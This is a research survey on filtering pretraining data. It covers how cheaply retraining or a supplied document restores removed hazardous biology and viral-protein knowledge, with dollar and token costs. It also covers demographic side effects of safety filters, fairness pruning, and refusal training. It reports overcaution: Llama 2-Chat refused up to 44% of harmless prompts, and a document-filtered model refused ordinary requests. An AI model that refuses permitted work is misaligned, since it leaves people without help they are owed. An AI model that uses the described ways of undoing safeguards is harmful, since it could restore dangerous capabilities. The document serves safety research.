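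In models with 650 million parameters, removing 0.11% of sequences raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102, removing 0.88% raised it by 0.125, and removing 4.8% raised it by 0.161. The narrowest filter had more than three-fifths of the effect of the broadest, which removed 42 times as much. Loss on other proteins hardly changed with any of the filters. Much of this levelling off in the effect on viral proteins probably occurred because the narrowest filter already covered the viruses whose proteins the unfiltered models predicted best.

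Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as it did in the text experiments. Removing all viral proteins raised the loss on them by 0.006 in the smallest model and 0.173 in the largest. Extending the filter to close relatives of viral proteins made almost no difference in the smallest model but raised the loss by another 0.086 in the largest.

The filtered models were not hard to retrain. Training on the missing protein families brought the largest filtered model back to the level of the unfiltered one for between $47 and $79 of computing. The cost rose with model size, and the 650-million-parameter model needed less than a third as much computation as the largest. Retraining slightly worsened predictions for other proteins, but by far less than it improved predictions for viral ones.

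Here too, the size of the initial loss poorly predicted how hard it was to reverse. At 650 million parameters, performance on the group of proteins that filtering had hurt most was back to normal by the first check. A group that had lost much less needed at least roughly seven times as much computation to recover.

Harmless retraining also had a different effect from the one O'Brien and colleagues saw. When Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins only, its predictions for viral proteins improved too, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one benchmark and 33% on another. O'Brien and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text, which has little to do with virology, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same task on closely related data. A model can learn a skill from related examples but can't learn a specific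 fact about a pathogen that way, so filtering may be harder to undo for facts than for skills.

### Tokens, money and access to the data

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable, but their results are more similar than these conclusions suggest. The table's costs for the medical experiments come from applying Maiwald and colleagues' price for computing to the token and parameter counts.

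| Experiment | Parameters | Test of recovery | Tokens | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million | Under 1 cent |
| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | 1.03 billion | Predicting medical papers | 2.09 million | About 4 cents |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Answering questions on hazardous biology | 305 million (end of test) | About $50 |
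| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins | 800 million to 1.3 billion | $47–79 |

The protein models took the most tokens to restore. The two teams disagree mainly because they compare filtering with different things. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with earlier safeguards, which failed much sooner, while Maiwald and colleagues, who also supplied the $50 estimate for the *Deep Ignorance* retraining, compare it with what an attacker could afford. Both comparisons are fair, but the second matters more to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues make much the same point when they say that anyone equipped to retrain a model for 100 steps could run a few thousand more at very little extra cost.

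Much of the difference between the medical experiments and the others comes from how they test recovery. 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, roughly one novel. A model can pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers from that much text, which lowers its loss, but it can hardly learn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's results support this. They retrained their largest models well past the point where the models predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Even then, the models with suppression were worse on medical questions than the models with filtering alone. The token counts in the medical experiments are therefore useful for ranking methods, but they probably understate the retraining needed to restore medical expertise.

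It is unclear how model size affects the number of tokens needed to recover what was removed. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, while in the protein experiments, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. These shares are not directly comparable, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while the protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens. The larger protein models also learned faster during retraining, but had more to recover.

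Removal is more expensive to undo in a larger model, because each token costs more to process. With the same number of tokens, retraining a model 100 times the size of O'Brien and colleagues' would cost about $5,000 instead of $50, enough to deter a curious amateur but not a well-funded group.

The computing costs don't include the cost of finding suitable data, which may be the larger obstacle. WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good text for retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Real instructions for dangerous work should be harder to collect than the fairly harmless papers in WMDP. But nobody has measured how good the data has to be, and an attacker may manage with a smaller or messier collection.

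Protein sequences, however, are easy to find because public databases already sort them by species. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed material is hard to find. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models. Their results give this some support, because models trained without certain viral families did not learn to predict those families well from the others.

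### Documents placed in front of the model

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert to answer unaided but trivial with the abstract at hand. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the prompt included the abstract.

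Filtering out more facts doesn't stop a model from using them when a document supplies them, because the model can still read. A developer could prevent this only by removing so much that the model no longer understood ordinary scientific prose. Many models now come with search tools, so they may be able to find the missing document with a single query.

Circuit breaking did better here. Models with it, whether filtered or not, tended to fail the questions even when given the answer, because the method disrupts the processing of such text as well as the memory of it. So filtering and circuit breaking partly make up for each other's weaknesses. But none of the models, including those with both safeguards, withstood retraining combined with a supplied abstract.

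How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a dangerous document with a search tool can also read it without a model's help. That argument works for a simple fact, but less well for a technical paper that a novice can't follow, where the most useful thing a model could offer might be an explanation. The test doesn't settle the question, because looking up an answer in an abstract is much easier than combining several papers or working out why an experiment failed. A filtered model might do worse at those harder tasks because it lacks background knowledge. Testing it on them would show whether filtering still gives some protection once the documents are available.

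The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. It could train one filtered model for everyone and give only vetted researchers access to a library of sensitive papers, which the model could read for them.

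## What happens when the data removed is by or about particular groups of people?

Safety filters remove text by and about some groups at much higher rates than text by and about others. In the one experiment that varied the strength of detoxification, stronger settings widened the gap between how well a model handled African American English and White-aligned English. Developers can also deliberately remove some of the data for a group that dominates a training set so that the model treats people more evenly. This often works for small classifiers, but giving the smaller group's examples more weight usually works about as well and discards no data. There is little evidence on how deliberately removing data in this way affects language models that generate text.

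### What a list of obscene words removes

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the standard version of C4, which excludes documents containing any word on an obscenity list, with a version made without that filter. The filter removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the tokens, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, whatever their subject. Of 100,000 removed documents that the researchers sorted by topic, only 31% fell under largely sexual topics. Other topics included medicine, science, law and politics.

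A statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data estimated the dialect of each document. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

Even without the word list, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of documents, compared with 0.07% after filtering, so the list is not the main reason the corpus contains so little of the dialect. Other filters may have removed more of it, including one that drops any page to which a language detector assigns less than a 99% probability of being in English. A dialect model trained on tweets may also fail to recognise the dialect on ordinary web pages.

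Dodge and colleagues also checked which identities were mentioned in the documents the word list removed. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were more likely to appear in removed documents than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read a random sample of 50 and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. The list mostly caught offensive or sexual documents in this sample, but it also removed ordinary discussion of gay people's lives. The researchers recommend against using word lists and expect models trained on the filtered text to do worse on text from and about minorities, though they did not train any models to check.

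### Who newer filters remove

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters over web pages collected in August 2024. They matched the names in the text to Wikipedia entries and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed. Their "post-colonial" group covers people with origins in former colonies, including African Americans and other minorities in Western countries.

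| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity list used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list of hateful terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Classifier used for *Dolma* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
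| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter based on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters target harmful text, and most of them removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. But they removed so little text that women's share of mentions barely changed. The obscenity list lowered it from 21.5% to 21.2%. The Reddit-based quality filter had a larger effect, raising women's share to 24.7%. Developers who care about who appears in a corpus should therefore check the quality filter as well as the safety filter.

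Part of the gap between men and women comes from what the sentences were about. Among Western women, the occupation the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, although it was not among the group's most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Some removals were mistakes, as HateBase's most frequent matches included "married to" and "of white", along with words that appear in histories of slavery.

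Stranisci and Hardmeier used only one threshold for Perspective, and it removed about 0.1% of mentions. The strictest toxicity filter on C4 removed 39% of the data, and Stranisci and Hardmeier's results don't show whether the gap between groups would grow at that strength. Because they counted people with Wikipedia entries, their results are also weak evidence of how filters treat ordinary people or dialects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that modern open corpora often underrepresent and misrepresent African American English.

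### Stronger detoxification and minority dialects

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested the effect on the model itself by detoxifying GPT-2 in four ways. The method closest to filtering trained it further on non-toxic comments. Two methods steered it away from toxic text during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

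The researchers then measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. They measured it on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English, and non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

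They also varied the strength of the other steering method, GeDi, which combines the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model. Without detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting shown, it was almost 400 times as high, so the probability that the model gave to the correct next token fell from about a third of its level on White-aligned English to about a four-hundredth, on a geometric average. That makes the model useless for the dialect. The strongest settings matter less in practice, though, because GeDi at its default strength made perplexity nearly infinite and the researchers used a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

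Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models did worse on African American English prompts than on White-aligned English prompts in fluency, style and especially staying on topic. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often when the prompts were in African American English.

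Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with toxicity even in harmless text. A method that learns from such labels will push the model away from the dialect and the identity words as well as from abuse. Filters trained on the same kind of labels could have the same fault, but the size of the effect may be quite different when a developer filters the pretraining data, because this experiment applied its methods to a finished model and three of the four did not alter GPT-2's weights.

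### Fewer women in the training images

In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described a similar side effect in an image generator. The company filtered violent and sexual images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset. Most of the removed images did not break the company's content rules, because OpenAI had set the thresholds to catch nearly every bad image.

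OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with and without the filtering. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined total. A shift that small seems unlikely to explain the change in the pictures by itself. The filters may have removed a larger share of the pictures of women in business than of women in general, or the model may have exaggerated a small imbalance.

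The company suggests that the removal was uneven because the original dataset may have contained more sexualised pictures of women and the classifiers may have been biased. Classifier bias would matter more to a developer choosing a threshold, because a better classifier could remove the same amount of harmful material while losing fewer harmless pictures of women.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting the images that remained. It trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, then gave each image the weight

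$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}.$$

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts in training as if it appeared four times. The company deliberately used a weak classifier that could detect that pictures of women had become rarer but not learn exactly which pictures the filter removed. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original levels, and the model's pictures looked much more like those of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

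Reweighting restores a group's share of the training but not the variety of the removed images. Very large weights could also lead the model to reproduce training images exactly. OpenAI found in the same work that the model sometimes did this, mostly with images that had many near-copies in the dataset, and a large weight acts much like adding copies.

### Cutting the larger group down to size

In deliberate pruning, the imbalance is there from the start and the developer removes data to correct it. Suppose a training set has 9,000 examples from one group and 1,000 from another. Cutting the larger group to 1,000 leaves 2,000 examples, so balancing discards 80% of the data. With $k$ groups, if the smallest makes up a share $s$ of the data, the share discarded is

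$$1 - ks.$$

Here $k$ is 2 and $s$ is 0.1. The share of data discarded rises quickly when a group is rare or when a developer balances several characteristics at once. Dividing people by two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands gives 30 groups. If the smallest group is 0.5% of the data, balancing discards 85% of the data.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested this on four standard datasets. Each group contained the examples that shared both a correct answer and another attribute. In CelebA, for example, the task was to tell whether a celebrity had blond hair, and the smallest of the four groups was blond men. The paper measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate. The share discarded in the table is calculated from the paper's group sizes.

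| Dataset | Share discarded by cutting | No balancing | Cutting | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour and sex) | 96.6% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 84.3% |
| Waterbirds (bird type and background) | 95.3% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| MultiNLI (logic of sentence pairs) | 95.6% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 69.6% |
| CivilComments (toxicity and identity mentions) | 81.1% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

Cutting data raised worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, even though it discarded most of the examples. Reweighting, which draws examples from small groups more often, did about as well, with differences within the variation across five runs. A more complex method, which concentrates on whichever groups have the highest error, did much better on MultiNLI but no better overall on the other three datasets.

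In CelebA, only 2% of the men are blond, so a model can get most answers about men right by always answering "not blond". Throwing away data to balance the groups makes this shortcut useless. Balancing can also help for a mathematical reason. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that it can lower worst-group error in a simple classifier if the data contain enough extreme values. A larger group has more of these values, and they can pull the boundary between classes to a position that suits the larger group.

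Reweighting depends more than cutting on how the developer trains the model. A large network can eventually fit every training example, and after that the weights may make little difference. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with little protection against overfitting, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 with cutting. Cutting was also more than six times as fast per pass through the data. These are good reasons to cut a dataset for a small classifier, but they don't show that the discarded examples were worthless.

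The study reports results only for complete balancing, so it's unclear whether removing half as much data would have given most of the benefit. It also doesn't report overall accuracy, which a developer would expect to fall.

### Equal numbers are not always fairest

*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured both average and worst-class accuracy while removing more and more data. Most of its experiments used classes of photographed objects, not groups of people, but the same reasoning would apply to any groups that differ in how hard they are to learn.

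They start with two classes whose measurements follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The first class is tightly clustered, with a standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of 0.5, and the second is more spread out, with a $\sigma_1$ of 1. A model has to choose a cut-off between them. If the classes are equally common, the cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first class and 12.1% of the second, because the second class's wider spread makes it harder to classify.

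The lowest possible worst-class error comes from a cut-off of −1/3, which misclassifies 9.1% of each. Ordinary training arrives at this cut-off when the numbers of examples satisfy

$$\frac{N_0}{N_1} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1},$$

so the easy class should have half as many examples as the hard one. Starting from equal numbers, a developer would reach this by discarding a quarter of the data. The worst error falls by three percentage points, while the average rises by about 0.7, from 8.45% to 9.1%.

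Real data rarely follow such neat curves, so the researchers' method estimates difficulty from a first model's errors. If $r_k$ is the accuracy on class $k$ and $d$ is the share of the whole dataset to keep, the share of class $k$ to keep is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1-r_k)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the average error rate. Suppose two classes are the same size and the model gets 90% of one and 60% of the other right. To remove half the data, a developer would keep 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one, choosing at random within each.

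On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes of object, removing half the images this way raised worst-class accuracy from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than six points. Reweighting the full dataset by the same error rates raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. On another dataset, worst-class accuracy kept improving until only 30–40% of the images were left.

Pruning methods designed to save computing time gave very different results. Accuracy on the worst class was generally highest with 80–90% of the data left. One of these methods had arguably the best average accuracy in some tests, but by the time it had cut CIFAR-100 to a tenth of its size, it had removed some classes completely. A developer who checked only average accuracy could miss this.

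### Removing the examples that do the most harm

If some examples in the larger group cause most of the unfairness, a developer could remove those and keep the rest. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to find them. It estimates how much each training example raises or lowers the model's accuracy on each group, then combines these estimates, giving extra weight to the groups on which the model does worst. It removes every example whose combined effect is negative. The method needs group labels for a small validation set but not for the training data.

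The test task was to judge whether celebrities in photographs were young or old. The training set had 40,000 examples from the larger groups (young women and old men) and 10,000 from the smaller ones (old women and young men).

| Treatment | Examples removed | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.7% |
| Cutting to equal numbers | 30,000 | 68.5% |
| Reweighting | 0 | 75.6% |
| Removing the most harmful examples | About 10,000 | 75.6% |

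The targeted method removed a third as many examples as balancing and raised accuracy by seven points more than balancing did. But its accuracy only matched that of reweighting, which removed nothing. Its main advantage over reweighting is that it doesn't need a group label for every training example. It needs a lot of computing, because the researchers usually estimate the effects from 100 separate models, each trained on half the data.

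The researchers also varied the number of examples they removed. Their rule of removing every example with a negative score took out slightly more than the number that gave the best worst-group accuracy. Removing examples at random, either from the whole dataset or only from the larger groups, improved accuracy much less per example removed.

Many of the most harmful examples were mislabelled, such as people whose platinum blond hair was marked as grey. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing these errors, which would help even in a balanced dataset. When the researchers instead removed five whole categories, such as young people labelled as having grey hair, worst-group accuracy reached only 68.4%.

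Vysogorets and colleagues found that random removal within classes works better than choosing examples by score, but the scores they tested measure how useful or difficult an example is for the model in general. Jain and colleagues succeeded with scores that measure an example's effect on the worst-served groups, which is much closer to what they want to improve.

The benefit of removing data also depends heavily on the untreated model used for comparison. On the hair-colour task, Jain and colleagues' untreated model had a worst-group accuracy of 45.9%, while Idrissi and colleagues' had 79.7%. Idrissi and colleagues chose the training settings and stopping point using worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they made these choices without group labels, their untreated models' worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 15.6 points across the four datasets. Careful tuning can therefore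 provide much of the improvement before a developer removes any data.

### Adding examples and then pruning them

Developers can also correct an imbalance by adding data. For gender, they can copy each training sentence and swap the gendered words and names, so that "he" becomes "she" and "king" becomes "queen". The label stays the same, which teaches the model that gender shouldn't affect its answer. This doubles the dataset, and many of the copies are useless because the original sentence contained no gendered words.

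Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, pruned the doubled dataset. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, to detect sexist tweets or toxic comments. They scored each sentence by how much the model's output changed when the gendered words changed. They then kept a random 30–50% of the original sentences and up to 50% of the swapped copies, choosing the copies with the highest scores first. The final dataset was never larger than the original.

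Their main measure of fairness was demographic parity,

$$DP = 1 - \left|P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{original}) - P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{swapped})\right|.$$

A model that flags 12% of the original test sentences and 9% of their gender-swapped versions scores 0.97 on parity. On all three datasets and with both models, training on the pruned data gave better parity than training on every original and every copy. Keeping the copies with the lowest scores gave the worst results, so the choice of examples mattered more than the number.

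The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The researchers report that detection performance fell by no more than 3%, but they had tried 18 combinations for each way of ranking the examples and picked the fairest one that met this limit. In a separate test that kept all the original sentences, adding more high-scoring copies improved parity but often made detection worse. Parity alone can also mislead, because a model that flags nothing scores a perfect 1. The researchers did not report worst-group accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly with those for cutting and reweighting.

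### From small classifiers to language models

The text classifiers in these experiments were already pretrained on large amounts of text, so discarding 81% of the comments used to fine-tune BERT leaves its general knowledge of English in place. Removing the same share of a pretraining corpus would take away much of that knowledge, so the results don't show how much demographic text a developer can safely remove from pretraining data.

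Groups are also harder to define in web text. Each photograph in CelebA has one label for sex, but a web page may mention several groups, quote people from others and have no named author. Deleting pages about one group would also remove text about others.

The closest evidence from language models comes from Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, who found that removing toxic sentences reduced stereotyping in small models more than removing harmless ones did. They selected sentences by toxicity, not by the group they described. The finding suggests that developers who want less stereotyping should remove text because of what it says about people rather than because it mentions them.

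Changing the mix of sources in training data might reduce a bias between two groups without removing text about either. Dodge and colleagues found that in C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model whose pretraining used C4 showed the same preference, although the researchers did not show that the text caused it. They also thought it would be very hard to correct many biases at once by changing the mix of sources.

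### Does less text about a group make abuse of it harder to detect?

An abuse detector can fail a group by missing abuse of its members or by flagging harmless text about them. Removing examples of abuse from the training data seems more likely to cause missed abuse, and removing ordinary text about the group seems more likely to cause false flags.

Results on the CivilComments dataset give some indirect evidence. In that dataset, 16.4% of comments that mention one of the listed identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of other comments, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. Idrissi and colleagues tried balancing the data by toxicity alone and by all four combinations of toxicity and identity mention. Without balancing, worst-group accuracy was 61.3%.

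| What the researchers balanced | By reweighting | By cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and non-toxic comments | 67.5% | 51.2% |
| All four combinations | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The two kinds of cutting discarded similar amounts of data, 77% and 81%, but one lowered accuracy by 10 points and the other raised it by about the same amount. Both also cut the number of harmless comments mentioning an identity from about 90,000 to roughly 12,000. They differed in whether mentioning an identity still predicted toxicity in the comments that remained. After the first kind of cutting, about 61% of comments mentioning an identity were toxic, compared with 40% of the others. After the second, both figures were 50%.

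Reweighting toxic and non-toxic comments left the same link between identity and toxicity but kept all the harmless examples, and worst-group accuracy was 16 points higher than when some were removed. Losing ordinary comments about a group therefore seems to do the most damage when the remaining data still associate the group with abuse. Safety filters could create this situation if they removed harmless discussion of a group but missed subtle hostility towards it. But the experiment changed only the fine-tuning data, and worst-group accuracy doesn't show which of the two errors changed.

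Adding labelled examples of stereotypes to training data can also help a model detect bias, even if a developer would not want a chatbot to repeat those examples. Tomar, Murthy and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Stereotype Detection as a Catalyst for Enhanced Bias Detection*, found that models trained to detect both stereotypes and bias detected bias significantly better than models trained on bias alone. Training on sentiment as the second task showed that the improvement came from the link between stereotypes and bias, not merely from learning two tasks.

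Evidence from pretraining is less worrying but also less specific. When Longpre and colleagues set their C4 filter to its strictest level, scores on Toxigen, the test of subtle hostility to minorities, barely changed. But those scores are averaged across many groups, which could hide a larger loss for one of them. A direct test would remove different amounts of text about a single group before pretraining, fine-tune every model on the same labelled abuse, and count missed abuse and false alarms separately for that group. It would also need control models trained with equal amounts of unrelated text removed.

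## Can a model recognise and refuse harms it was never taught about?

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data if post-training includes examples of what to refuse. It is less clear whether such a model can refuse dangerous questions and still answer harmless ones about the same subject. The best evidence that it can comes from a very small model in an artificial world. Heavy filtering for toxicity, however, does seem to make hostile text harder for a model to recognise.

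### The argument that removal weakens refusal

The worry rests on three premises:

1. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it as harmful.
2. To recognise a kind of harm, a model needs to have met it in training.
3. Removing harmful text takes that exposure away.

If all three are true, a developer who removes enough harmful text ends up with a model that is worse at refusing. But "recognise" covers more than one ability, and a model can have one and lack another. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how people catch botulism. The model may be able to tell that the question is about medicine. It may also be able to tell that this question is harmless, while a question about producing the toxin in quantity is not. It then has to answer the first and refuse the second.

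Models trained on filtered data still see some harmful text, because filters miss some of it and the refusal examples used in post-training contain the requests that the model should refuse. Most experiments therefore test whether a fairly small number of post-training examples can make up for what a filter removed from pretraining, rather than how models handle a harm that was completely absent from their training.

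### The case for keeping harmful text

The toxicity experiments support the argument best. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on the most strictly filtered text were clearly worse at learning to identify toxic text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, scores for detecting toxicity rose steadily as the share of 4chan text in the training data increased to 25%. Both tests required models to tell hostile text from harmless text, often about the same people, but neither measured whether a model could refuse a request.

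Meta used similar reasoning when it decided not to remove toxic text from the training data for its Llama 2 models. According to the company's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), keeping the text would make the models more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, avoid accidentally erasing some demographic groups from the data, and reduce the number of examples needed for safety tuning.

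Only the claim about safety tuning concerns refusal, and it is hard to assess. Meta reports observing that models trained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer examples for safety tuning, but it gives no figures and describes no comparison between otherwise identical models. It also cites three earlier papers, but two of them, by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, measured the side effects of detoxification, not how many examples safety tuning needs.

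Meta may not have kept much toxic text. Its classifier gave a score of 0.5 or more to only about 0.2% of documents in a sample of the English text. This figure could be too low because Meta averaged the scores of each document's lines, so a document with 30 clearly hateful lines and 70 harmless ones would score about 0.3 and not count. Still, a filter using the same classifier and cutoff would have removed only one document in 500, so the decision not to filter is less likely to have greatly changed how the models learned to refuse.

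Keeping toxic text in the training data also didn't stop the finished models from refusing harmless requests. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) tested Llama 2-Chat, the safety-tuned version of Llama 2, on non-toxic prompts involving different demographic groups. The models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters refused 19%, 17% and 35% of the prompts, and refused another 3%, 3% and 9% in ways that the researchers classed as harmful in themselves. In total, the largest model refused 44% of the prompts, while an earlier Llama model without safety tuning answered all of them. These results show that exposure to toxic text is not enough to make a model good at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They don't refute Meta's claim, because a Llama 2 trained on filtered data might have done even worse.

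### Recognising harm without refusing, and refusing without recognising it

A model that refuses everything will refuse harmful requests without recognising them, and a model can also recognise harm and comply anyway. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a paper on models that write code, cites evidence that information about harmfulness can remain inside a model even while it produces harmful answers. If a filtered model complies with a harmful request, filtering may have damaged its ability to recognise harm, or the model may have learned too little about how to respond once it recognises harm.

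Post-training seems to improve recognition as well as refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) disabled refusal in several models. Those with full safety training still gave far fewer harmful answers. A model trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training either gave harmful answers or lost much of its general ability. The paper concludes that safety training changes how a model represents harmfulness as well as when it refuses. In one family of models, supervised fine-tuning produced less of this change than the preference training that followed, so brief training on safety examples may not be enough.

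This counts against the idea that models must learn to recognise harm during pretraining, though all of these models were probably trained on plenty of harmful text at that stage. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused a substantial share of requests before any instruction tuning, which suggests that their pretraining data included refusals too.

Unlearning experiments also suggest that a model can lose knowledge but keep its tendency to refuse. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studies methods similar to RMU. Pushing activations in a random direction, as RMU does, had only a marginal effect on refusal. Using a direction linked to refusal instead could make the model refuse harmless instructions or stop it refusing harmful ones. But the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", so the results don't show whether the unlearned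 models understood what they were refusing.

### Refusal training after medical filtering

Rathi and Radford tested recognition and refusal directly in the models they had trained on data with medical text filtered out. To test recognition, they trained a linear probe on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others, using about two million labelled examples. Probes on the filtered models were only slightly less accurate than probes on the unfiltered ones. Small models trained with token filtering did worse, but the gap closed as models grew.

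A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also trained the models to refuse. They fine-tuned 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to answer common health questions with a one-sentence refusal and to respond normally to general, non-medical requests. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. The model trained with loss masking, which receives medical words as input but doesn't learn to predict them, refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. Neither refused notably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

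The result for token removal is surprising because the model with the least medical knowledge was the best at refusing medical questions. If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model refused at most half of these questions, which is poor for a model that had just been trained to refuse them. It could answer them fairly well, so it may have needed more examples to overcome its tendency to do so. With longer training it might have reached the same refusal rate, in which case token removal makes refusal quicker to learn but doesn't raise the final rate.

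The document-filtered model's failure matters more for current practice, because most developers who filter out dangerous science remove whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*. But the failure may depend on how the researchers taught the models to refuse. When they repeated the experiment with a single special token in place of a written refusal, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. The model trained with token removal again did much better. Document filtering may therefore make it harder for a model to learn when to write a refusal, but not much harder to recognise medical questions.

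In both versions, the models were supposed to refuse every medical question, and none of the ordinary requests was about medicine. The models therefore only had to recognise the subject and refuse, without separating harmful medical questions from harmless ones. The medical questions were the kind that worried people type into a search engine.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Rathi and Radford attribute the difference between medical text and toxicity to what the models saw in training. Most words in a toxic sentence also appear in harmless ones, so even a model trained on filtered text has still seen them and has to detect toxicity from how the writer uses them. Medical text is full of words that a model trained with token removal has hardly ever seen. To refuse medical questions, that model only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is much easier.

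This would also explain why the three filters gave different results. Token removal hides medical words completely, so they stand out afterwards. Loss masking leaves them visible, and document filtering leaves many of them in pages on other subjects. With both of these methods, medical words are partly familiar to the model, so the boundary is harder to find.

The researchers checked their explanation with probes that had to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, both subjects the filter had targeted. Token-filtered models separated either subject from non-medical text about as well as the unfiltered model did, but they were substantially worse at telling the two apart. Document-filtered models did not have this problem, probably because they had been trained on more text about both. The test used only models with 61 million parameters, the smallest in the main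 experiments, so the difficulty might shrink in larger models, as it did for medical text in general.

A developer might want a model to explain how a vaccine works but not how to make a virus spread more easily. To a model trained on neither topic, both requests look like the same kind of unfamiliar text, so training it to refuse one may lead it to refuse the other. If this problem doesn't shrink, token filtering is poorly suited to subjects that have both harmful and harmless uses. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow fine control within the removed material. For closed models, they suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users.

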